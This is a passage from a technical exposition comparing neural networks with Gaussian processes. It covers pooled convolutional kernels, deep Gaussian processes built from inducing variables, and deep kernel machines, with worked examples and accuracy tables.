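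For example, suppose the images a = (p, q) and b = (q, p) each consist of two patches, with p and q at right angles, and the filter is exactly one patch wide. After one ReLU layer with weight variance 2 and no bias, identical patches have similarity 1 and different patches have similarity 0.318, as in the earlier table. These values already include the factor σ_w².

The flattened kernel compares left with left and right with right. This gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a with itself and (0.318 + 0.318)/2 = 0.318 for a with b. The pooled kernel averages all four pairings. For a with itself, these are p–p, p–q, q–p and q–q, which gives (1 + 0.318 + 0.318 + 1)/4 = 0.659. For a with b, the same pairings occur in a different order, so the result is again 0.659 and the pooled kernel does not distinguish the shifted image from the original.

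A third image, c, serves as a comparison. Its two patches are at right angles to each other and to both p and q. The table also shows what regression predicts for b after training on a alone, with label 2 and noise variance 0.25.

| | Flattened | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a with itself | 1 | 0.659 |
| Similarity of a with b | 0.318 | 0.659 |
| Similarity of a with c | 0.318 | 0.318 |
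| Prediction for b | 0.51 | 1.45 |
| Remaining variance at b | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Under the flattened kernel, the shifted copy b is no more similar to a than an image that has nothing in common with a. With pooling, the prediction and variance at b equal those at a, as if the training set had contained b.

This invariance also limits what the regression can learn. If a has label 2 and b has label −2, the pooled regression predicts 0 for both, and more data cannot separate them. Real networks lose less information, because each position in a deep layer depends on a large region of the image, and the arrangement within that region still affects the output. Pooling discards the region's location in the image, though not completely near the edges, where a shift moves part of the picture out of the frame.

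### Max pooling

Average pooling, unlike max pooling, is linear, so it fits the theory easily. The covariance between two averages is the average of the pairwise covariances, so one extra sum gives the new kernel.

A Gaussian limit still exists with max pooling. Novak and colleagues argue, taking the layers to infinity one at a time, that max pooling leaves the channels independent. The variance also stays finite, because the square of a maximum is never more than the sum of the squares. These two conditions are enough for the central limit theorem. The kernel, however, is difficult to calculate. With 2 × 2 windows, each entry is the expected product of two maxima, each taken over four values from one image, so it depends on eight correlated Gaussian values. The ReLU formula involves only two. Novak and colleagues give no general formula for max pooling. In the two-patch example, taking the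 maximum over both positions would also make a and b identical, since the larger of two responses does not depend on their order.

### The cost of the pooled kernel

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues show that evaluating the flattened kernel for two images takes little compute, about as much as one forward pass through the network with a single channel per layer. Computing their kernel for a 32-layer ResNet on MNIST took 3 hours and 40 minutes on two graphics processors, and inverting the matrix then took 43 seconds on one. They replaced the ResNet's usual average pooling with a flattened output layer because pooling would have required more compute.

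Pooling raises the number of covariances per pair of images from d, the number of positions in an image, to d². A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so each layer needs about a million covariances per pair, and 45,000 training images form about a billion pairs.

To avoid this, Novak and colleagues estimate the kernel by a Monte Carlo method. They draw M random networks with n channels each, run the images through them, and average the products of the pooled activations. Pooling happens within each network, so the method doesn't need to store covariances between positions. The variance of the estimate shrinks like 1/(Mn), so many narrow networks work about as well as a few wide ones. Finite width also adds a bias, but in their tests it was small compared with the random error. The estimate has to be fairly precise because regression inverts the kernel matrix. Accuracy dropped when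 the number of samples was close to the rank of the matrix, where small errors in the kernel become large errors in its inverse.

Even so, the group could not run the pooled kernel on all of CIFAR-10 before publication. They added that result later using *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), a software library for such calculations. The library translates each operation in a network into the matching operation on kernels, so a user can define an architecture once and get both the finite network and its infinite limit. It uses Monte Carlo sampling for kernels with no known formula.

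### Accuracy against trained networks

On MNIST, the ResNet kernel of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues misclassified 0.84% of test images, compared with 1.21% for the fully connected kernel of Lee and colleagues and 0.41% for a trained ResNet. The ResNet kernel's result is strong for a method with about ten adjustable numbers, but MNIST is too easy to distinguish methods well. CIFAR-10 is harder, and the table gives the test accuracies Novak and colleagues report on it for trained networks that fit every training label.

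| Architecture | Gaussian process | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.9% | 54.5% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 67.1% | 66.7% (small learning rate), 75.2% (large learning rate, ReLU) |
| Convolutional, average pooling | 77.4% | 85.2% |

Switching from a fully connected architecture to a convolutional one without pooling adds 8 percentage points for the Gaussian process and up to 21 for trained networks. Novak and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the Gaussian process can gain only from the filters being local, while trained networks can also gain from sharing them. Among eight-layer networks, trained convolutional ones did much better than trained locally connected ones, while the corresponding Gaussian processes performed identically.

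However, the advantage disappears from the table when the learning rate is small. It was also absent in a smaller experiment with three-layer networks and 500 training images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, where both kinds of trained network approached the same Gaussian process as channels were added. So weight sharing matters most with large learning rates, which also break the correspondence with a fixed kernel. The unpooled network's accuracy rose to 82.4% when it did not have to fit every training label.

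The comparison with pooling is less even because Novak and colleagues searched over many trained networks but evaluated only one pooled Gaussian process. Tuning could therefore explain part of the 8-point gap, and they leave that question open. The larger comparison by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found a similar result, so tuning is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

The unpooled kernel set the record for a fixed kernel on CIFAR-10 when Novak and colleagues published it, but other fixed kernels soon did better, as Yang (2019) notes in *Tensor Programs I*. In the *Neural Tangents* experiments, the kernel of a wide ResNet with pooling beat the unpooled convolutional kernel, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images.

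### Almost any architecture

Yang replaced these separate proofs with a general theorem. It covers any network built from three operations: multiplying by a Gaussian random matrix, adding vectors, and applying a nonlinearity to each coordinate. The same matrix may be used repeatedly, so the theorem includes recurrent networks, and a small extension adds layer normalisation and attention. The output weights must be independent of everything else in the network, and the nonlinearities must grow more slowly than e to the power x². This version excludes networks whose forward pass uses both a matrix and its transpose. In tests on four architectures, including a transformer, the distance between the kernel of a finite random network and its limit fell like one over the square root of the width. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026)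 supplies a theory of how fast such networks converge, measured by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the network's distribution into its Gaussian limit. Because the theorem gives nearly every architecture a Gaussian process limit, knowing that a particular network has one explains little about it.

### Invariances and learned features

The pooled kernel clearly accounts for one part of a convolutional network, its built-in invariance to shifts. An auditor can find this invariance without a Gaussian process. Apart from edge effects, if a network moves its filters one pixel at a time and averages over all positions at the end, shifting the input does not change the output, whatever the weights. The kernel adds a measure of how much this invariance improves accuracy. With no learned filters, pooling raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67.1% to 77.4%. Better tuning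 cannot explain this gain, because the unpooled figure was the best result of a search and the pooled one came from a single configuration.

The pooled regression is also easier to inspect than a fully connected one. Its prediction is an average of g over the regions of the image, so an auditor could map which regions raised the score for "ship" and which lowered it. The estimate of g at each region is a weighted sum of its similarities to regions of the training images. CIFAR-10 has about 46 million such training regions, too many to inspect one by one, but the largest terms in the sum might be informative.

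Such a map would explain the Gaussian process, but it would explain a trained network only as far as the two agree. The pooled kernel is still fixed before training, so the similarity it assigns to two photographs of a wheel does not depend on whether wheels matter to the task. It would not reveal a wheel detector that a trained network had developed. To reveal one, the kernel would have to depend on the labels, as it does in convolutional deep kernel machines.

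## Networks whose forward pass equals a stack of Gaussian process means

The results so far concern random networks, or networks so wide that training leaves their hidden layers unchanged. Claim (c) is that each layer's computation in a single network of ordinary width, whatever its weights, can be treated as the posterior mean of a Gaussian process. In *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes*, Dutordoir, Hensman and colleagues (2021) worked out how to do this for fully connected layers.

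They built on the deep Gaussian process, which Damianou and Lawrence introduced in *Deep Gaussian Processes* (2012) to get the benefits of depth from small datasets. Damianou and Lawrence fitted models with up to five layers to 150 images of handwritten digits and scored each depth by a lower bound on the probability of the data. Five layers scored best. They used a bound because nobody can compute the exact probability, which requires averaging over all possible hidden values, and these enter the next layer's kernel nonlinearly. They made the bound computable by using inducing variables.

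### Inducing variables

Exact Gaussian process regression inverts an n × n matrix, which takes time proportional to n³. Inducing variables reduce this cost. In the simplest case they are the values u₁, …, u_M of the unknown function at M chosen locations, with M much smaller than n. The user approximates the posterior by giving these M values a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance S, and the rest of the function follows by conditioning:

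mean at x = k_u(x)ᵀ K_uu⁻¹ m

variance at x = k(x, x) − k_u(x)ᵀ K_uu⁻¹ (K_uu − S) K_uu⁻¹ k_u(x)

k_u(x) lists the covariances between the function's value at x and each inducing variable, and K_uu holds the covariances among the inducing variables. Training adjusts m, S and usually the locations to bring the approximation close to the true posterior. The computation now takes time proportional to nM².

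The worked example from the start had one training point with label 2 and a test point with similarity 0.8 to it. If we put one inducing variable at the training point, its exact posterior has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. The formulas then give mean 1.28 and variance 0.488 at the test point, as before.

The mean formula does not contain S. Many regressions, with different data and error bars, could produce the same mean of 1.28 at the test point.

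| Label at the training point | Noise variance | Mean at the test point | Variance at the test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.488 |
| 3.2 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.68 |

The weights of an ordinary trained network can determine a posterior mean, but they leave the variance open. In *Neuronal Gaussian Process Regression* (2020), Friedrich proposes that the brain performs Gaussian process regression and designs a finite network that computes both the mean and the variance. Each first-layer neuron corresponds to one inducing variable and responds with the kernel value between that variable's location and the input. A weighted sum of these responses gives the mean. A separate branch computes the variance, using an extra hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs. Networks trained only to predict labels have no such branch.

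### Passing means through a stack

Hensman and Lawrence (2014), in *Nested Variational Compression in Deep Gaussian Processes*, gave every layer of a deep Gaussian process its own inducing variables and noticed that the result resembled a neural network. Each layer's mean is a weighted sum of kernel responses. With a radial basis function kernel, each response is a bump centred on the location of one inducing variable, so the stack of means is a deep version of the older radial basis function network. Other kernels would give other activation functions.

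They also point out that adding neurons to a network gives it more parameters to overfit with, whereas adding inducing variables only brings the approximation closer to the exact posterior. They add that a network passes a single value from each layer to the next, while the deep Gaussian process passes a mean and a variance.

The second difference affects the prediction itself, because passing only each layer's mean forward does not generally give the mean of the deep Gaussian process's output. Suppose that at some input the first layer's posterior has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the second layer's mean function is a single bump, exp(−z²/2). Passing only the mean forward gives exp(0) = 1, but averaging the bump over the whole distribution of z gives 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the first layer's variance were 0.01, the average would be 0.995, almost the same as passing the mean forward. A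 forward pass therefore approximates the deep Gaussian process's prediction well when there is little uncertainty about the hidden layers' values, but can be far off when there is more. This is why Dutordoir and colleagues call the network a point estimate.

### From bumps to activation functions

Radial basis functions work poorly as activation functions in deep networks, so Dutordoir and colleagues looked for inducing variables that would give the usual activation functions. A network layer with input weights W, output weights V and nonlinearity φ computes Vᵀφ(Wx). The mean of a Gaussian process layer is Bᵀk_u(x), where B = K_uu⁻¹m. The two are equal if B = V and k_u(x) = φ(Wx).

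The first equation can be satisfied for any output weights V by setting m = K_uu V, which gives B = V. The second is impossible to satisfy for most nonlinearities when the inducing variables are function values, because k_u(x) then consists of kernel responses. But an inducing variable can be any linear summary of the unknown function f, such as a weighted integral, and changing the summary changes its covariance with f(x).

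Every kernel k has a space of functions with an inner product ⟨·,·⟩ such that ⟨k(x, ·), g⟩ = g(x) for any function g in the space. Dutordoir and colleagues define the inducing variable of neuron j as u_j = ⟨f, g_j⟩, where g_j is the response they want the neuron to have. The covariance of u_j with f(x) is ⟨k(x, ·), g_j⟩ = g_j(x), so the layer's posterior mean is a weighted sum of the chosen responses. Stacking these means gives the forward pass of a deep network.

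For the kernel they take the arc-cosine kernel of infinitely wide ReLU layers, and for the responses

g_j(x) = ‖x‖ ‖w_j‖ φ(cos θ_j)

where w_j is the neuron's list of input weights and θ_j is the angle between w_j and x. (A constant 1 added to every input provides the bias.) With ReLU this is exactly the usual neuron, because ‖x‖‖w_j‖ max(0, cos θ_j) = max(0, w_j·x). With softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that they define as φ(t) = log(1 + exp(3t)), the match to a standard neuron is only approximate. An input pointing directly away from w_j produces 1.6% of the response to an input of the same length along w_j, and this residue grows with the input's length. A standard softplus would fall to zero. The equality is exact only for networks built from the modified neurons.

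In this construction, the nonlinearity is part of the regression and supplies the functions that sum to the posterior mean. In the picture described at the start, each layer instead computed a posterior mean and then applied a nonlinearity to it.

### Which nonlinearities and kernels fit together

u_j is well defined only if its variance is finite, but for ReLU the variance is infinite. We can calculate the variance by splitting functions on a sphere into waves of increasing frequency n, as a Fourier series does for functions on a circle. Let λ_n be the variance the kernel assigns to each wave of frequency n, and a_n the size of that frequency in the nonlinearity. If w_j has length 1, each wave adds a_n²/λ_n to the variance of u_j.

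With ReLU and the arc-cosine kernel, this ratio is the same at every frequency that both contain. For inputs with two variables and the added constant, the coefficients that Dutordoir and colleagues list give a ratio of 1/6. There are 2n + 1 waves of frequency n, so frequencies 2, 4, 6 and 8 add 0.83, 1.5, 2.17 and 2.83 to the sum. These contributions keep growing, so the sum is infinite.

The ratio is constant because the arc-cosine kernel is the average product of two ReLU responses, which makes λ_n proportional to a_n². So the kernel that describes random ReLU networks under claim (a) cannot be used for ReLU neurons under claim (c). The two claims therefore do not combine into a single account of a ReLU network.

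Softplus has no sharp corner, so its high-frequency components decay faster and the variance is finite. Dropping all frequencies above a cutoff also makes the variance finite for ReLU, but the variance then grows with the cutoff. In the same example, the variance of u_j is 8 with a cutoff at frequency 8 and 39 with a cutoff at 20. The more closely the truncated function approximates ReLU, the more the training objective penalises its use, and the fitted model ends up too smooth and too uncertain. With many input variables, the truncated function also approximates ReLU poorly.

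The kernel and the nonlinearity must also contain the same frequencies. ReLU and softplus are each a straight line plus a symmetric function, so they have no odd frequencies from 3 upwards, and neither does the arc-cosine kernel. The Matérn kernel, a common choice for moderately rough functions, contains every frequency. If we combine it with softplus neurons, no inducing variable carries information about those odd frequencies, so the uncertainty about them never shrinks with more data. In a test on synthetic data, Dutordoir and colleagues found that the Matérn model overestimated its variance for this reason, while the arc-cosine model did not.

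In a less favourable follow-up, *Spherical Inducing Features for Orthogonally-Decoupled Gaussian Processes*, Tiao, Dutordoir and Picheny (2023) report that neuron-like inducing variables make the mean more flexible, but that the variance is typically less accurate and tends to be too large. The radial basis function kernel also causes problems. The paper adds a second set of inducing variables, which has no counterpart in the original network, to express the part of the function that the first set cannot. This improved predictions on several benchmarks.

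### The narrow layers in between

Unlike a standard network, a deep Gaussian process has an explicit list of function values between one set of neurons and the next. To give a network such a list, Dutordoir and colleagues factor each weight matrix between hidden layers into two thinner ones. The first computes a short list of values from one layer's neurons, and the second feeds that list to the next layer's neurons. With 128 neurons on each side and eight values in between, the connection has 2,048 weights instead of 16,384, so it can represent only some of the possible matrices.

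They argue that this is a mild restriction, because weight matrices often turn out to be close to low rank after training. As Hensman and Lawrence note, it also disappears if the list in between is as long as the smaller of the two layers. A standard network then fits the algebra without any loss, but its deep Gaussian process has very wide layers, which causes a problem of its own. (For a deep Gaussian process, width means the number of values passed between layers. The number of neurons is the number of inducing variables.)

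### Adding error bars to a trained network

Dutordoir and colleagues used the correspondence to train a deep Gaussian process. They first trained a network with factored weights in the usual way, then copied its weights into the means of the deep Gaussian process and set every covariance S close to zero. Next, they continued training with a different objective, which rewards probability assigned to the correct labels and penalises distributions over the inducing variables that are far from the prior. This second stage fitted the variances, which the network lacked.

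On a two-dimensional classification problem, a network with 100 hidden units per layer was very confident even far from all the training data. After the second stage of training, its predicted probability in those regions moved towards 0.5.

They then tested three-layer models with 128 units per layer on seven regression datasets from the public UCI repository. On five of the seven, the converted model assigned higher probability density to the true test values than the network it started from. It also consistently beat a deep Gaussian process with standard inducing variables. The comparison with the starting network is not very demanding, however, because that network's error bar for every input was its average squared error on the training data. Any method with wider error bars for harder inputs would have had an advantage.

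To test the models on images that differed from the training data, Dutordoir and colleagues rotated the test images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, by up to 180 degrees and applied four kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10. The converted models were about as accurate as the networks but assigned higher probability to the correct labels. Only the final fully connected layers were Gaussian processes. Ordinary convolutional layers extracted the features, with max pooling in the MNIST models and residual connections in the CIFAR-10 models. The experiments therefore support the models' uncertainty estimates, but most of each image network had no Gaussian process counterpart.

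The second stage of training is a drawback for an auditor because it changed the means as well as the variances. The converted models generally predicted the UCI test values more accurately than the original networks, so they were computing different functions, and their error bars describe a retrained model, not the original network. An auditor could keep the means fixed and fit only the covariances. This would preserve the forward pass, but its output would still differ from the deep Gaussian process's average prediction wherever the hidden layers are uncertain.

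### What happens as the stack gets deeper

A deep Gaussian process also needs a sensible prior, because the prior determines the error bars where there are no data. Stacking layers worsens the prior in two ways, one related to depth and one to width.

*Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks* shows that deep stacks lose degrees of freedom and traces this to the chain rule. The slope of a composed function is the product of its layers' slopes. With a radial basis function kernel and one value per layer, the layers' slopes are independent Gaussian numbers. If we choose the kernel so that the average size of the composed function's slope stays at 1 at any depth, the typical slope (the geometric mean) is still only about 0.017 after ten layers, and a few extremely steep places keep the average up. The function is almost flat nearly everywhere, and once two inputs land on the same hidden value,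 no later layer can separate them.

With several values per layer, the slopes form matrices. In a product of many random matrices, one direction dominates, so the representation responds to only one direction of change in the input. This happened within six layers when each layer had five values. With more than 100 values per layer, the effect was small in the simulations, even over hundreds of layers, and it is probably small in the wide, fairly shallow networks that were common in 2014.

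Other work finds similar failures under different assumptions. *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (2017) proves that the output tends to a constant if H·s²/ℓ² is below 1, where H is the number of values per layer, s² the kernel's variance and ℓ its length scale. This happens because each layer multiplies the expected squared distance between two inputs' representations by at most H·s²/ℓ². *Support Collapse of Deep Gaussian Processes with Polynomial Kernels* (2025) shows that, for a range of polynomial kernels, the functions either concentrate around zero or grow ever larger, and that the safe range between the two narrows as the model grows.

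One of the two main repairs connects the original input to every layer, which kept the matrices well behaved in 50-layer stacks. The other, which *Deep learning with differential Gaussian process flows* (2018) attributes to Salimbeni and Deisenroth, gives each hidden layer a prior mean equal to its input, so the layer only learns a correction. Residual networks use the same idea. *Continuous-depth Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) still treats residual models as the strongest baseline with a fixed number of layers.

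Adding layers may not improve even a stable stack. In *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026), the standard training method had almost the same test error with two to five layers on seven datasets. The paper attributes this to the method's simplified posterior. On the largest dataset, which concerned proteins, an alternative without that simplification had an error of 0.745 with two layers and 0.669 with four.

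### What happens as the layers get wider

Widening the layers avoids the loss of directions but removes the benefit of stacking. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, prove that a deep Gaussian process with any of the standard kernels becomes a single Gaussian process with a fixed kernel when its layers are infinitely wide, as a neural network does. The collapse is more striking for deep Gaussian processes because neural networks gain capacity as they widen, whereas a deep Gaussian process of width 1 can already approximate any function if its kernels are flexible enough.

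The infinitely wide model loses the ability to adapt its kernel. At finite width, the posterior mean is an average over many regressions, each with a kernel determined by a different possible set of hidden functions, and the labels affect each kernel's weight in that average. This is a Bayesian form of claim (d). Pleiss and Cunningham illustrate it with a noisy step function. A two-layer model of width 1 fits the jump because its first layer can stretch the input there, so that points on opposite sides are no longer similar. The infinitely wide model, whose kernel depends only on distance, smooths over the jump.

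They then measured the effect of width on six UCI datasets, sampling from the posterior so that approximations would not distort the results. Deep Gaussian processes predicted best at width 1 or 2, and the hidden layer's kernel almost always explained the training labels better in narrow models. Bayesian neural networks did best with 8 to 16 hidden units, since they need some width for capacity. Depth helped when the prior covariance was held equal, with a three-layer model giving better test likelihood than a single Gaussian process on five of the six datasets.

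Networks trained in the standard way showed a weaker version of the pattern. On CIFAR-10, residual networks were most accurate at widths between 500 and 1,000. On MNIST, accuracy peaked near a width of 1,000 with stronger weight penalties, but with very weak penalties wider networks lost little or no accuracy. Pleiss and Cunningham suggest that their theory may not apply with such weak penalties, because they correspond to an implausibly broad prior. They also kept the penalty fixed as width changed, and concede that other training settings might give different results. These experiments are fair evidence that width can reduce adaptation, but they do not show that wide networks are worse in practice.

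Forward passes match posterior means despite all of these problems, because the match follows from algebra and holds even when the prior isn't sensible, but the error bars do depend on a sensible prior. Anyone converting a network into a deep Gaussian process has to keep the layers narrow enough for the hidden functions to matter, and add residual or input connections if the stack is deep.

### Reading a neuron as an inducing variable

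Under this correspondence, every hidden neuron serves as one summary of the unknown function that its layer represents. Some summaries are more informative than others. In a radial basis function network, the summary, called an inducing variable, is the function's value at a particular location. In the first layer, that location is a possible input, so an auditor can display it and read off what the layer computes there. In later layers, it is a point in the space of hidden values, and perhaps no input produces it.

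With softplus neurons, even the first layer has no such locations. Each inducing variable is an inner product between the unknown function and a neuron's response, and its mean, from m = K_uu V, mixes the output weights of all neurons with overlapping responses. If a neuron responds to fur in photographs, the translation gives a value for the inner product between the layer's function and that neuron's response, but finding out that the neuron responds to fur still requires the usual methods, such as looking at the inputs that activate it.

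The narrow layers are easier to inspect. Hensman and Lawrence fitted a three-layer model to the signal strengths of 30 wireless access points, recorded by a robot moving around a building. The model received only the time of each measurement, and each of its two hidden layers had three values. In plots, the first hidden layer formed a closed loop like the robot's path, and the second added the path's corners. People can read these hidden layers, but doing so required a three-dimensional representation and a known path for comparison. Rotating or reflecting the hidden values produces an equally good solution, so fitting the model again would give a different picture, and an auditor could interpret the shape of the loop but not any single coordinate.

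The construction also does not explain how a layer learns its representation. Every layer uses the same arc-cosine kernel, and everything specific to the task is in the weights taken from the network. For example, the second layer treats two photographs of dogs as similar if the first layer gives them similar values, but the construction does not explain why training made the first layer do so.

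## Deep kernel machines

In *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) derive hidden representations from the labels instead of copying them from a trained network. They take a deep Gaussian process to infinite width in a way that lets the labels shape every hidden layer, and find each layer's Gram matrix by maximising a single objective. The resulting method, which they call a deep kernel machine, has a Gram matrix for each layer but no hidden neurons to inspect.

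The calculation can continue from the Gram matrix G alone because most common kernels depend on their inputs only through inner products. The radial basis function kernel, for instance, depends on the squared distance between two inputs, which is G(x, x) − 2G(x, x′) + G(x′, x′). Below, K(G) is the kernel matrix computed from G.

### Copying the labels

As the width N of the layers in a deep Gaussian process grows, each Gram matrix G_l concentrates around K(G_{l−1}), its expected value given the layer below, just as in a wide random network. The evidence from a fixed set of labels does not grow with N.

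An example with a single input, whose label is 2, shows the imbalance. Suppose the layer below predicts a variance of 1 for the hidden values, the output's variance equals the mean square of the hidden values, and there is no noise. Raising the mean square from 1 to 2 makes the label more probable, but increases its log-probability by only 0.65. With 1,000 hidden values, the same change lowers the prior log-probability by about 154. The prior therefore far outweighs the label, and the mean square stays close to 1.

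Yang and colleagues restore the balance by giving the model N identical copies of the labels and treating each copy as a separate output. With 1,000 copies, the gain is 653 instead of 0.65, and the hidden layer changes. Both sides now grow in proportion to N, so they stay balanced at infinite width.

The copies contain no new information, so the model counts the same evidence many times. As a result, all uncertainty about the hidden Gram matrices disappears in the limit. A narrow deep Gaussian process averages over many possible kernels, but a deep kernel machine uses a single learned kernel, so it has less protection against overfitting.

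### The objective

Dividing the log-probability of the Gram matrices by N and letting N grow gives the quantity to maximise:

log p(Y | G_L) − Σ_l ν_l KL( N(0, G_l) ‖ N(0, K(G_{l−1})) )

The first term is the log-likelihood of the labels Y given the last Gram matrix, and it is higher when the representation suits the task. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Here the two distributions are Gaussians, one with the layer's actual Gram matrix G as its covariance and the other with the matrix K predicted from the previous layer. For n inputs the divergence equals ½[tr(K⁻¹G) − log det(K⁻¹G) − n], where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and det the determinant. The weight ν_l is the layer's width divided by the number of label copies.

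With one input and one hidden layer, every matrix is a single number. Keep the predicted variance of 1, the label 2, no noise and a linear output kernel, which makes the output variance equal to G. Apart from constants, the objective is

−½ log G − 2/G − (ν/2)(G − 1 − log G)

Setting its derivative to zero gives νG² + (1 − ν)G − 4 = 0. The table shows the positive solution for several values of ν.

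| Weight ν | Optimal G | Divergence from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 3.26 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.0002 |

Without a penalty, G is 4, the variance that makes a label of 2 most probable. At ν = 1, G is 2, the geometric mean of 4 and the predicted value of 1. As ν grows without limit, G approaches 1 and the model becomes the fixed-kernel Gaussian process of ordinary infinite-width theory.

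One input cannot show how the labels change similarities. For linear kernels with equal weights and no noise, Yang and colleagues solve the general case:

G_l = G₀ (G₀⁻¹ G_{L+1})^{l/(L+1)}

G₀ is the Gram matrix of the inputs and G_{L+1} is the Gram matrix of the labels, so the Gram matrix changes from one to the other in equal multiplicative steps across the layers. For example, two inputs might be at right angles while their labels, over several outputs, have correlation 0.8. If ν equals the number of outputs, the correlation between the inputs is 0.35 in the first of two hidden layers and 0.62 in the second. If the labels instead have correlation −0.8, the hidden correlations are −0.35 and −0.62. The hidden layers therefore depend on the labels, as claim (d) requires.

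Nonlinear kernels have no such formula, so the user has to find the maximum by gradient ascent. The linear objective provably has a single maximum. For a nonlinear kernel, Yang and colleagues started from very different Gram matrices on four small datasets and reached the same solution every time, though they think counterexamples may exist. A repeatable solution is useful to an auditor because refitting a network usually changes its individual neurons.

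### How a layer treats a new input

To handle large datasets, deep kernel machines use inducing points and learn only the Gram matrix G_uu among those points. Each layer then has to work out the similarity of a new input to them. Let k∗ hold the new input's kernel values with the inducing points, and K_uu the kernel values among the inducing points, both computed from the previous layer. The new similarities are

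k∗ᵀ K_uu⁻¹ G_uu

This is the formula for a Gaussian process posterior mean, with learned similarities in place of labels. The input's similarity to itself follows the variance formula for inducing variables, with G_uu in place of the covariance S. So each layer performs a regression with a Gram matrix fitted to the task. This is close to the full picture of stacked regressions, except that the layers pass on similarities instead of activations.

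In the one-input example with ν = 1, suppose the training input is also the inducing point, and the previous layer's kernel value between it and a new input is 0.8. Feature learning raises the new input's similarity to the inducing point from 0.8 to 1.6, and its similarity to itself from 1 to 1.64. If the kernel value were 0, neither similarity would change. Feature learning therefore affects a new input only to the extent that the previous layer already relates it to the inducing points, and inputs far from all of them keep the fixed kernel's values.

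### Checks on small datasets

Yang and colleagues compared the theory with a deep Gaussian process that had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. They trained it on 50 points from the yacht dataset using Langevin sampling, a form of noisy gradient descent. Training changed the hidden Gram matrices greatly and brought them close to those of the deep kernel machine. The hidden values were also very nearly Gaussian, as the theory predicts. On other small datasets, a width of 128 was usually enough for a good match. These tests support the derivation, but they used models with strongly weighted labels and provide little evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

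Learning the Gram matrices also improved predictions. On eight of nine UCI regression datasets, the deep kernel machine had a clearly lower test error than a Gaussian process of the same structure with fixed Gram matrices, and on the ninth the two did equally well. The error fell from 0.94 to 0.58 on the yacht data, but only from 4.21 to 4.10 on the largest dataset.

### Images

A full Gram matrix for CIFAR-10 would have 51.2 million rows, one for each position in each training image. Even ten inducing images would need 10,240 rows. *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2023) avoids matrices of this size by using inducing points that have no spatial layout. A learned linear map combines these points into artificial patches, which the convolutional kernel can compare with patches of real images.

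Their largest model follows the layout of a 20-layer ResNet. It correctly classified 99.3% of test images in MNIST, 92.7% in CIFAR-10 and 72% in CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The best fixed kernel in their comparison had reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10. Training the largest model on CIFAR-10 took about 77 hours on one graphics processor.

They also varied ν in a smaller model, with these test accuracies:

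| Weight ν | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (fixed kernel) | 72.2% | 53.7% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 71.1% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 99.2% | 87.9% | 64.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 89.5% | 65.6% |
| 0 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 65.9% |

Comparison with the top row overstates the benefit of feature learning. Novak and colleagues' pooled kernel also had fixed representations, but it scored 77.4% on CIFAR-10 without inducing points. The inducing-point approximation probably accounts for much of the low accuracy in the top row, and learned Gram matrices may partly compensate for the approximation. The gap between 91.2% and 92.7% is a fairer measure of the benefit, although the models also differ in architecture and training.

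Setting ν to 0, which removes the penalty, did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct labels. The prior therefore mattered more for calibration than for accuracy.

An infinitely wide model also lacks the randomness of a finite-width one. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) restores some of it by replacing the learned Gram matrix at each training step with a random matrix whose average is the learned one. With this noise and longer training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 94.5%, compared with 93.7% without the noise.

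A neural network with the same architecture also reached 94.5% when trained with Adam, a common optimiser, but 95.4% with stochastic gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, the deep kernel machine scored 75.3%, while the network scored 74.1% with a variant of Adam and 79.4% with stochastic gradient descent. The deep kernel machine took almost six times as long as the network for each pass through the data. It also used a ν of only 0.001 and an approximation to the divergence, so the most accurate version does not follow the original theory closely.

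### Testing whether a task needs learned features

Experiments can vary ν to control how far the Gram matrices can move. *Flexible infinite-width graph convolutional networks and the importance of representation learning* (Anson, Milsom and Aitchison, 2024) does this for graph networks, whose layers combine each node's activations with those of its neighbours.

Learned representations made little difference on three citation networks, where linked papers usually share a subject. On Cora, one of these networks, the fixed kernel scored 82.8% and the deep kernel machine 81.5%. Learned representations made a large difference on a network of Wikipedia pages about squirrels, where the task is to predict a page's traffic and linked pages often differ in traffic. There the fixed kernel scored 27.0%, the deep kernel machine 57.7% and a trained graph network 58.5%. Across nine datasets of this type,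 the improvement was larger where linked nodes less often had the same label (p = 0.04). Learned representations also improved results on each of six molecule datasets.

An auditor can use this to check whether a fixed-kernel explanation could be adequate for a task. It does not show whether a particular trained network learned features, since a network may learn them even on a task that could be solved without them.

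### Ordinary neural networks

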